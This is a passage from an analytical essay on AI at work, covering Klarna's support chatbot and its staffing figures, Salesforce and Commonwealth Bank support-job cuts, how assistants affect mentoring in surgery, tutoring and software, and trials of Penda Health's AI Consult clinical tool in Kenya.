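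Paying top workers to write and correct answers would be fairly simple, because it is ordinary work. Paying for past chats is harder, because no one can tell which of thousands of conversations produced a given suggestion. A bonus shared among the people whose chats the AI firm used would be imprecise but workable. The case for a bonus is stronger if the company later uses the same chats to train a chatbot that works without support workers.

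### Klarna and the work of 700 people

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, launched an OpenAI-powered customer service chatbot at the start of 2024. A month later, Klarna (2024) announced that the chatbot had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time support workers. The company said customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with people, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. It expected the chatbot to add $40 million to that year's profit.

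The company did not explain how it arrived at the figure of 700. If a full-time worker puts in 160 hours a month, 700 of them work 112,000 hours, which leaves just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. At the old 11 minutes each, one customer at a time, those conversations would have needed over 2,600 workers. But people can handle several chats at once, the 11 minutes may include waiting, and the chatbot had probably taken the easy questions. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried it in 2024, found that it repeated the help documents accurately and soon passed Orosz on to a person. Ivanova quotes Orosz calling it "basically a filter to get to customer support".

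A filter is still valuable and still replaces people, but it makes the comparison between two minutes and 11 unfair, because the chats left to humans are the long ones. The expected $40 million divided by 700 workers is about $57,000 each, a plausible sum for wages, office space and management. If the $40 million came mostly from support, Klarna was counting on saving labour costs rather than selling more.

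Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, did not claim that the chatbot would only assist workers. The announcement promised "more interesting challenges for our employees" and kept the option of a live worker, but it also urged politicians to think about the effects on society. The company was more careful with journalists. Hogg (2024) reports in *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* that a spokesperson said AI did not directly explain the fall in headcount during 2023, but also said that Klarna now needed "fewer people to do the same thing" and had stopped recruiting outside engineering.

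### Two new support workers

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had gone too far by giving cost too much weight in its decisions, and that the result was "lower quality". *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (The Star, 2025) carries the interview, in which he also promised that customers would always be able to reach a human. Many newspapers took the interview as proof that replacing support workers had failed.

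The recruitment he described had begun with a pilot of two people, who could log in from anywhere in Sweden at hours they chose, much as Uber drivers do. Klarna hoped to attract students, people in the countryside and its own keen customers. According to Ivanova, the workers were freelancers whose pay started at 400 kronor, about $41, presumably an hour. A spokesperson told her that apart from these freelancers the company still did not replace employees who left, and that it was "very much still AI-first".

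Siemiatkowski wanted the new workers, hired on flexible terms, to eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents who answered Klarna's customers, and perhaps to provide better service. He did not plan for them to take work back from the chatbot. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that he clarified his remarks within two weeks.

His admission is hard to reconcile with the claim a year earlier, in 2024, that customers were as happy with the chatbot as with people. Both could be true if the chatbot did well on simple questions, which dominate the average, and badly on disputes and hardship cases, where customers most want a person. Satisfaction scores for each kind of question would show whether this happened. A company that looks only at the overall average will learn about such cases late, perhaps from complaints.

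Meanwhile, by November 2025, Siemiatkowski was telling investors that the chatbot did the work of more than 853 full-time workers and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025), a publication on customer experience. By Klarna's own measure, the chatbot's work had grown by the equivalent of 153 workers since the company's first announcement.

| When | What Klarna said | Employees |
|---|---|---|
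| 2022 | – | More than 7,000 |
| February 2024 | Chatbot does the work of 700 support workers | About 4,200 |
| May 2025 | Will invest in human support; still AI-first | About 3,000 |
| February 2026 | Expects under 2,000 employees by 2030, with no layoffs | Just under 3,000 |

The employee counts come from *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Hogg, The Star and Munis, 2026). A fall in headcount can miss jobs that AI replaced and include losses that it didn't cause. The support workers whom the chatbot displaced mostly worked for contractors, and shares in Teleperformance, a large call-centre operator, plunged after the 2024 announcement. If Klarna stopped buying the work of 700 people from such a firm, its own headcount would not change. Klarna also outsourced more of its operations after investors turned against financial start-ups in 2022 and its valuation collapsed, so some of the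 jobs that vanished from its payroll may have gone to contractors.

Klarna has become less hesitant about the connection. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, it credited "AI-enabled productivity" for changes in its costs. Revenue had risen 104% since the end of 2022 while headcount had fallen 49%, so growth in demand did not protect jobs as it had for bank tellers. Siemiatkowski says pay per employee has risen nearly 50%, so the people who stayed shared in the gain. He also expects people who deal with large retailers such as Nike to remain essential, because that business depends on relationships.

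"No layoffs" means that Klarna doesn't replace people who leave, which is about 20% of employees each year. At that rate 3,000 employees would become 1,920 after two years if nobody were hired, so Klarna could recruit quite a lot of people and still meet the forecast of under 2,000 by 2030. It has also shrunk more slowly than it predicted. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski expected about 2,500 employees within a year, but the following February Klarna still had nearly 3,000. Attrition spares current employees from dismissal, but it leaves fewer jobs for applicants, who aren't included in counts of layoffs.

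Klarna's workforce was still 50% smaller in the spring of 2026 than at the start of 2022, according to City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter*. Even so, International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026), published in November, names Klarna and Ford as companies rehiring because AI had disappointed. Klarna did hire some people to answer customers, but its published employee numbers do not show a reversal of the decline.

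### Salesforce's reassurance and the Commonwealth Bank's apology

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software and AI agents that answer customers, used the complement framing much more plainly than Klarna. In the summer of 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, played down the prospect of mass layoffs and said that AI augments people without necessarily replacing them. Around the end of that summer, he said on a podcast that the company had cut its own support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. By then, AI agents were handling about half of its conversations with customers.

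Salesforce explained that it had moved hundreds of support staff into other work, such as sales, and no longer needed to fill every support job that fell vacant. But those hundreds are far fewer than the 4,000 support jobs that were lost. The reassurance was true for the staff who moved, and the 5,000 who stayed may well do more interesting work with AI. It was wrong about support jobs at Salesforce, which fell by 44%. Benioff might answer that total employment is what counts, and that AI agents now follow up sales enquiries that the company never had enough people to call back. Those follow-ups are new output, but agents make the calls, and the jobs created for people are in closing the sales, which not every support worker can do.

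Both companies had reasons to talk up how much AI could do. Salesforce was selling the agents it described, and Klarna, which had wanted to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", was preparing to sell shares to the public. Their figures for work done by AI are therefore weaker evidence than their headcounts, which also have a gap because they leave out contractors.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a much smaller case, but it clearly tests the employer's forecast. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this before Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It conceded that it had not properly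 considered everything relevant to the decision and that the jobs were not redundant.

The software company's assistant may have freed up managers' time by reducing the calls that reached them. If the union was right about the team leaders at the bank, they were the first to be affected by its mistake, because the bot did less than expected and they had to answer calls instead of coaching. A month's trial with the 45 people still in place would have revealed this before anyone received notice.

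The bank reversed its decision because the workers had a union and a tribunal where they could challenge its numbers. Few support workers at outsourcing firms have either. According to Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, a revised European directive will require companies to consult before such decisions, with financial penalties if they don't.

### How often do companies change their minds?

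Stan reports the most widely quoted figures, which come from the research and advisory firm Forrester. Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted laying off workers for AI. It expects companies to quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, with the jobs returning in cheaper countries or at significantly lower wages.

The first number measures regret, which an employer can feel without rehiring anyone. The second is a forecast. To know how common reversals are, we would need a tally that follows a fixed set of companies from the announcement of AI layoffs to their payrolls a year or two later, and nobody has published one. Named cases can't show how common reversals are, because newspapers report a company that changes its mind as news but rarely return to one that cut its support staff and carried on.

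Disappointment with AI projects is common. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only one project in four had delivered the return it promised, and 16% had spread across the whole company. Nearly two-thirds of the executives said that fear of falling behind made them invest in some technologies before they understood the benefits. Companies that invest this way are likely to cut staff too early. McDonald's tried AI at its drive-throughs for three years and gave up after errors that included an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. However, this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and the tools have improved since. A company that brought workers back because its chatbot was poor may not need them once it has a better one.

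The terms on which jobs return also differ. Commonwealth Bank workers could keep the jobs they already had, while Klarna offered freelance shifts to new people. Forrester's prediction is worse than either for the people who were laid off, because a support job that reappears in another country helps whoever gets it but not them. Most of the software company's support workers were already in the Philippines, and the assistant improved their written English, which makes it easier for an American company to move the work there. An assistant that complements a worker in Manila can therefore replace one in Ohio, even though a person still handles each chat.

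## What assistants do to mentors in software, tutoring and surgery

At the software company's support centre, the assistant took over part of the managers' coaching, but good mentors do more than coach. As well as answering questions and commenting on what learners have done, they give learners real work that is a little too hard and stay close enough to step in. They also vouch for learners, so that other people will trust them with more.

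An assistant can give learners many of the answers and some of the feedback that a mentor would, but the rest of a mentor's role is harder to replace. Someone responsible for the patient, the customer or the code has to decide to let a learner try, and a manager choosing whom to promote will probably want to hear from a person. Learners therefore need senior colleagues who have the time and a reason to involve them, and a new tool can remove that reason.

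### A surgeon who no longer needs a second pair of hands

Surgical trainees ran into this problem before chatbots were common, with a robot that makes no decisions of its own. A surgeon moves its four arms from a console several feet from the patient. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, spent two years observing robotic and traditional surgery at five sites and conducted interviews at 13 more teaching hospitals for *Shadow Learning* (2018).

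Traditional open surgery usually takes four hands, so the senior surgeon needs the resident, a doctor training to be a surgeon. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a senior resident called Kristen who leads such an operation with her supervisor's hands beside hers. Six months later she attends a robotic operation, which her supervisor can do alone. She is unlikely to operate for more than 15 minutes of the four hours. Her supervisor knows she needs practice, but also that she would be slower and make more mistakes. If she makes a mistake, he can take back control with a tap on a screen, in front of everyone.

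UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) quotes Beane's estimate that residents get 10 to 20 times less practice this way. Many finished training licensed to use robots but not skilled with them. The minority who became competent mostly bent the rules. Some specialised in robotics during medical school at the expense of general training, some rehearsed on simulators and with YouTube videos, and some operated with little expert supervision. Urology residents, whose teachers were the most experienced with robots, sought out departments where the senior surgeons were less skilled. Those surgeons trusted them because of where they had trained and were less able to spot their mistakes, which put patients at risk.

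Beane's work relies on close observation rather than a trial, and it doesn't measure patient outcomes. Hospitals have also changed their training since then. UCSF's 2025 curriculum requires online modules, hands-on sessions with the robot and simulator exercises, and CU Anschutz reports that residents now get practice time at the console once they have learned to assist at the bedside. Beane would probably consider these changes a partial remedy, since he recommends that learners struggle with real work, not only simulations.

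He found a similar pattern in research by Callen Anthony on an investment bank. Junior analysts pulled reports from software that valued companies, and senior partners interpreted them without the juniors. One group ignored this arrangement and did the analysis together. It worked more slowly and made errors that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole process. The group also discovered that software packages it had treated as interchangeable sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

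These cases suggest that a tool's effect on novices depends on who uses it and on whether the expert still needs the novice's work. In both, the expert benefited from the tool and could do without the novice. If that is right, novices should do better when they use the tool themselves and their work is still needed.

### A tool for the tutor

Tutor CoPilot meets both conditions. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested it with 783 tutors at FEV Tutor, a company that taught by text chat. The tutors' 1,013 pupils were in grades 3 to 6 in a southern US school district and had scored below grade level on a state test. When a pupil is stuck, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, then edit them, ask for new ones or choose a different teaching strategy. The pupil sees only what the tutor sends. To build the tool, researchers asked experienced teachers to think aloud about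 how they respond to mistakes, and turned that reasoning into instructions for a language model.

The researchers randomly gave 388 tutors the button and left 395 to work as usual for about seven weeks in spring 2024. They checked whether pupils passed the short test they must do at the end of each lesson before moving on.

| Tutors | Pupils passing, no tool | Pupils passing, with tool |
|---|---|---|
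| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lowest-rated third | 56% | 65% |
| Least experienced third | 61% | 68% |

The gains were smaller for better tutors, much as they were for better workers at the support centre. Among tutors who had the tool, the lowest-rated had pupils who did at least as well as those of the highest-rated tutors without it. These averages include tutors who had the tool but never used it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it in a session raised the pass rate by 14 points, which implies that tutors used it in about three sessions out of ten.

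The tool also changed how tutors taught. Across more than 350,000 chat messages, tutors with the tool were about 10% more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, while those without it were about 10% more likely to offer generic encouragement. Tutors sometimes found the suggestions "too smart" for the child and had to simplify them. Simplifying them still gives tutors practice in using their judgement, and pupils who have to explain their answers get more practice too.

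The evidence on lasting benefits is weaker. The researchers planned to use end-of-year maths scores as their main outcome, but pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, and the scores showed no significant gain. The researchers write that the tool builds tutors' skills, but they leave it to future work to test whether tutors retain those skills, which could be done by switching the tool off for a few weeks. They also didn't test the model teaching pupils without a tutor, so the trial can't show whether the company needed tutors for anything beyond passing on the model's suggestions.

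FEV Tutor already trained its tutors and had staff watch and rate samples of their sessions. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year, against at least $4,800 per teacher for a conventional coaching programme, so a company will be tempted to drop the human coach. But the button only helps tutors who realise they need help, whereas a coach who watches a lesson can point out a mistake the tutor didn't notice. Like the support centre's top performers, the expert teachers whose reasoning went into the model are less needed as mentors once the company has their methods in software.

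### Asking Claude before asking a colleague

Software teams are a harder test of the hypothesis because seniors and juniors use the same tools. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used its model Claude in 59% of their work and now took questions to Claude first that they once took to colleagues. One employee asked far more questions than before but put 80–90% of them to Claude. If all of these questions used to go to colleagues, the employee would have to ask five to ten times as many for colleagues to get the same number as before. Another said that Claude had reduced dependence on the team by 80%, but that the remaining 20% was crucial.

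About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their teams worked together. Others had less contact with colleagues, and several mentioned mentoring. A senior engineer was sad that juniors came with questions less often, but added that they "definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster". This suggests that fewer questions may not mean worse teaching, but it is one person's impression, at a company that sells the tool, in a study where answers weren't anonymous and keen users were probably more likely to respond.

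Seniors learn what juniors don't understand from the questions they ask, and lose that information when juniors ask Claude instead. The nurse-midwives in Salumbar lost the same information when health workers began asking a chatbot. Some engineers also missed what they used to learn by accident, when tracking down a hard bug meant reading a lot of unrelated code and seeing how the system fitted together. One senior engineer could check Claude's work because of years spent learning "the hard way", and would worry more about skills earlier in a career. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", since using Claude well takes skills that may fade with heavy use. Juniors have a different problem from qualified people who lose a skill, because juniors may never acquire it.

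Anthropic's teams have since tried to restore some of the contact. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had started to find the work lonely because everyone was mostly working with agents. The team added hackathons and lunches at which people program in pairs and show each other how they use the tool. Fung, an engineering head there, considered both a success and said that she learned something every time she watched someone work. A firm has to set time aside for this once the work itself no longer brings people together.

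### What maintainers stopped doing

The largest study of how an assistant changes developers' work with one another is *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024), which followed volunteers and employees who write open-source software from July 2022 to July 2024. GitHub, where most of them share code, gave maintainers of popular projects free use of its assistant, Copilot, and used a secret ranking to decide who qualified. The study compared developers just above and just below the cut-off, who should be much alike.

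Free access raised coding's share of developers' activity by 5.4 percentage points (12.4%) and cut project management's share by 10 points (24.9%). Developers also worked in projects with 17 fewer collaborators, against a baseline of 22. The shift was larger for developers who were less able or less established, by measures such as followers and time on the site. Hoffmann and colleagues present this as mostly good news, because maintainers have too much administrative work and prefer to write code.

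But the project management in this study includes reviewing other people's proposed changes and discussing problems that users report, which is where newcomers get feedback. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls the informal guidance that seniors give in such discussions "implicit mentoring" and warns that automated review may displace it. Maintainers with Copilot reviewed fewer changes, which relieves overworked experts but may leave beginners without a teacher. Hoffmann and colleagues did not track what happened to the beginners.

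The size of the effect is hard to believe. Only about 16% of the developers with free access ever used Copilot. If they account for the whole 10-point fall, their project management share must have dropped by about 60 points on average, which is impossible because it started at about 40%. Either the records miss a lot of use, or something other than Copilot also changes at the cut-off. The study also used an early version of Copilot that completed code as the developer typed, while current agents carry out whole tasks.

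A second study suggests that the shift towards solitary work may not hold for whole projects. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* reports that Copilot use increased a project's code contributions by 5.9% and also increased the number of contributors, but came with 8% more coordination time and more discussion. Developers on the edge of a project, who are often newcomers, had a larger increase in coordination time and a smaller gain in code than core members. The extra discussion could reflect more teaching, or tired maintainers taking longer to deal with code that its author doesn't fully understand.

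### Juniors with agents of their own

Interviews with engineers support both readings. For *From Junior to Senior* (2026), Feng, Yun and Wang interviewed 10 junior and 10 senior engineers from a range of companies in summer 2025. One senior warned that AI produces so much code that reviewers get exhausted and approve things they shouldn't. Juniors said their seniors were often too busy to review code thoroughly, and they liked being able to ask AI questions at any time. One junior's mentor had signed off by suggesting that the junior take any further questions to ChatGPT.

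The juniors still wanted to ask people why a team had built something in a certain way, because the reason was often only in somebody's head. Seniors also described teaching by asking juniors why they chose an approach and what they expect to happen next. They thought AI did this badly, as models tend to agree with whatever the user proposes.

Feng and colleagues also gave the juniors half an hour to fix three bugs in an unfamiliar program with Cursor, an AI coding tool. Five fixed all three. One junior, who fixed two in seven minutes, declined praise for being fast because "Cursor did the work". Afterwards, half the group rated their understanding of the program at 2 out of 5. Several said they would have used AI less with more time.

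So giving the novice the tool doesn't guarantee practice. A junior who lets an agent find and fix a bug is doing roughly what Kristen did at the second console, except that nobody has taken the controls away. The hypothesis needs a third condition, that the novice still does the difficult part. Tutor CoPilot met it because the tutor had to choose and adapt a reply while a child waited. Coding agents meet it only if the junior or the junior's manager decides to keep some of the difficult work from the agent.

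Seniors also need juniors less than they did. One senior told Feng and colleagues that AI can replace much of the work juniors do, so juniors will have to learn faster. But a senior engineer at Anthropic said that the tools make juniors bolder about the projects they take on. Ambitious projects of their own give juniors real practice, and surgical residents had no equivalent because they needed a senior's permission to operate.

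### Does a patient assistant teach better than a busy senior?

Losing contact with seniors might be worth it if juniors learn more from an assistant that answers at once than from a senior who is too busy to reply. Several randomised trials have measured what people learn with AI.

| Learners | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar code library | Answered questions or wrote code, as they chose | 17% lower on a later test without AI |
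| About 1,000 high-school maths pupils | Basic GPT-4 tutor during practice | 48% better in practice, 17% lower on a later exam without AI |
| 211 undergraduates studying an unfamiliar topic | Any tool they liked, for up to 35 minutes | 3.9 points higher on a test without AI a week later |
| 968 people practising empathic conversation | Commented on what they said | 0.98 standard deviations better on most measures |

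*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes Shen and Tamkin's trial of developers and notes that using AI did not save them significant time. Those who handed the coding over got the lowest scores. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), those who asked the AI about concepts scored above 65%. The maths and conversation trials come from a review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). In the conversation trial, people did all the talking and the AI coached them. This produced by far the largest gain in the table, although the trials measure things too different to rank strictly.

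*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the most encouraging trial for ordinary chatbots. Undergraduates studied subjects such as gene editing and wrote an essay. Straight afterwards, those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who scored 56.3%. A week later, about half of that gain remained, and they also wrote better essays without AI. They had spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more.

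About 61% of the students who used AI worked with it, mostly to get concepts explained, and 9% had it do the work for them. The students who delegated wrote better essays that day but no better ones a week later. This fits the developers' results, but if half of the students had access to AI and 70% of those used it, the 9% is about seven people. Students also chose how to use AI, so those who delegated may have been less interested to begin with.

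An assistant's effect on workers' unaided skill may also depend on their experience. Contractor and Reyes report that, in a study by Autor and colleagues, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of juniors. Novices at the support centre, however, stayed faster when the tool went down, which suggests that it had improved their unaided work. A support worker can see within minutes whether a suggestion satisfied the customer, but a junior lawyer may not find out for years whether a patent was well drafted, so a senior's comments matter more in patent law.

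None of the four trials in the table compared an assistant with a human mentor, and they mostly tested knowledge or short exercises. They support using an assistant to explain things and comment on a learner's own attempts, and it may well do this better than a senior who skims the code between meetings. They don't show that anyone learned to handle a project or operation that was going wrong, which is what surgical residents and junior engineers most need a senior for.

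### Who pays to train the next seniors

Mentors could respond by changing what they do. Feng and colleagues suggest that juniors submit two or three of their key prompts with their code, along with a short explanation of the approach, so that reviewers can follow their thinking. The seniors they interviewed disagreed about this. One thought that going over prompts was like questioning someone for using a help forum, and two preferred to sit down and work together. All these options take time, which mentors are already short of.

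Some of the teaching may happen as a by-product of working with AI agents. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and found that they were writing down unspoken knowledge, such as their standards for good code, to guide their agents. New recruits could read the same notes, which might answer some of the "why" questions they now have to ask a person, but they would still need to learn by applying the standards and making mistakes.

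Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that firms are building up a "capability debt". In Rohde's account, AI output makes it look as though a company can do without people, so it hires fewer of them, neglects apprenticeship, and discovers the loss only when something breaks. Rohde offers a theory and no new data, but Beane found this outcome in surgery, where the profession was producing too few experts to meet demand.

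Firms also have an ordinary economic reason to train too little. A firm that spends years developing a junior pays the whole cost, but a rival can then hire the trained worker. Firms used to recover some of that cost from the simple work juniors did while they learned. If agents do this work more cheaply, training becomes a pure expense. This is close to the sort of market failure that Gans asked for, and it would justify paying for apprenticeships more clearly than subsidising particular tools.

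Some developers think the old skills will not be missed. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), one compares them to handwriting, but another says that going through huge numbers of error logs before Copilot helped later. An Anthropic engineer pointed out that the worry about getting rusty assumes coding will one day go back to how it was. That is a fair point about writing code by hand, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. It is less convincing about judging whether the code is right, at least while companies still hold a person responsible for it.

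## An AI safety check for clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya

Tutor CoPilot helped only tutors who realised they were stuck and pressed the button. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its clinicians a similar button in February 2024 and replaced it within a year. Its tool, AI Consult, now checks the notes of every visit as the clinician writes them and raises an alert if something looks wrong. The clinician still decides what to do.

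Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of study and a one-year supervised internship and now works largely alone. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult. Park's *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics* (2025) reports that Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, compares the tool to a senior doctor who reviews a trainee's plan. Most of these clinicians had no senior doctor beside them, so the tool added a missing check more than it replaced anyone.

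### Why Penda dropped the button

*A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* covers eight months of the button version, during which clinicians used it in 22% of 258,106 visits. Use grew from 4% to 47% as Penda trained staff and appointed champions among the clinicians. The researchers still recommended a design that runs automatically, because a clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask for a check.

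Clinicians also struggled to sort good advice from bad. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians used the button. The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of them, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The doctors found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the clinician's revised notes fully removed a risk in the first draft. Penda's earlier audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice, so the outside reviewers probably applied a stricter standard.

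### One visit with AI Consult

In the new version, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems. The software then shows a green tick if there are no concerns, a yellow bell for advice the clinician can ignore, or a red pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before going on. Penda first tried checking the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had already explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

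OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) shows the notes from one visit before and after an alert. The clinician had ordered a blood count and a streptococcus test, which was negative, and had diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis. The blood count showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis left out this anaemia and recommended looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency. The clinician then added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

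The revised notes are better, because someone may now treat the anaemia. But the list of tests did not change, so the clinician seems to have written down the likely cause without confirming it. The notes also still list bacterial tonsillitis, despite the negative test.

### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians at each clinic to get the tool. After some clinicians left, 57 had it and 49 did not. For the 49 without it, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have raised without showing them.

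To judge errors, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the medical history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table covers visits from March onwards. Its error rates are calculated from the researchers' figures for relative reductions and errors avoided.

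| Type of error | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, with tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

These are useful gains, but the reviewers still found a treatment error in about half the visits where the clinician had the tool. When two reviewing doctors scored the treatment in the same visit, their scores differed by more than one point about a third of the time.

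Reviewers could judge only what clinicians wrote down. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, against 490 for the others. A clinician who listened to a patient's chest but didn't record it looks the same on paper as one who never listened. When Korom and colleagues had language models grade the notes, the grades showed a drop in treatment errors of about 20%, larger than the doctors found. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have been learning to write notes that a language model rates highly. That can't explain all of the improvement, since the doctors also found fewer wrong medicines.

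### What the coaching changed

For the first month, clinicians got some training and were then left to use the tool. During that month, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts, so showing clinicians the alerts hardly increased the number of problems they resolved.

Penda then began what it calls active deployment. Champions at each clinic coached their colleagues weekly, and clinical leaders discussed real cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. Managers told each clinician how many red alerts they had left unresolved and which tenth of their peers they were in, which surprised many of them. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, too late for an alert to help, so coaches taught them to write during the visit. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians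 with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest.

The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% in the first month to 16% afterwards, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. Toyama's amplification thesis predicts this result, since the same software did little until an organisation with experienced managers put effort into it. Penda also had electronic records, a clinical quality team and a system that let its leaders follow over 8,000 model responses a day. Clinics that still use paper may have more errors to catch, but they couldn't install AI Consult without building much of this first.

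The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coaching, though. During the first month Penda also rewrote the software, which had slowed down as more clinicians used it, so that answers took under three seconds on average. Only clinicians with the tool were coached on alerts, so the later figures compare the tool plus coaching with neither. Shadow mode would allow a cleaner test, in which managers coach some clinicians from their hidden alerts, show others the alerts without coaching, and measure how much each contributes.

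### Did patients get healthier?

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered. Whether patients seek care elsewhere is also an unreliable sign of how good their care was. Patients whom reviewers judged to have been given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had not (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the antibiotics they wanted.

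A larger trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, made patients' health its main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, followed 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The clinics' 103 clinical officers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. Researchers phoned the patients after three and 14 days. Six Kenyan family doctors then decided which cases were treatment failures, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned trip to a hospital, or harm from a missed diagnosis.

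Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Kawangware, had 329 patients in the group with the tool and 24 in the group without it. Michigan Public describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although slightly more failures occurred with the tool.

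The researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to show whether the tool has a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told Michigan Public that detecting a smaller benefit would take about 139,000 people, some 14 times as many as took part. Fourteen patients were hospitalised or died with the tool and 17 without, too few to compare, and the researchers attributed none of these events to AI Consult.

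The six doctors again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the tool made no detectable difference to the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or to the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. These measures depend less on a reader's general impression of the notes, so they give reason to doubt that care improved as much as the notes did. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

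Alastair Denniston, a co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many illnesses in primary care get better by themselves, so better decisions may barely change the results. A few patients may still gain a great deal. Njeri saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, where she heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she says, he would have gone home. The trial's two-week follow-up might not have revealed a missed diagnosis like this.

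Because of its design, the trial may also have underestimated the tool's benefit. It began at the same company four days after the earlier study ended, so many of the same clinicians probably took part in both. Unless the new random allocation repeated the old one, some clinicians in the group without the tool had just used it for up to 11 weeks, and anything they had learned from it would narrow the gap between the groups.

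*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar tool at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan for each of 660 patients and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then saw and treated the patient, and afterwards rated both plans without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients. Academic doctors who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave no sign that workers were detecting more cases of malaria, anaemia or urinary infection.

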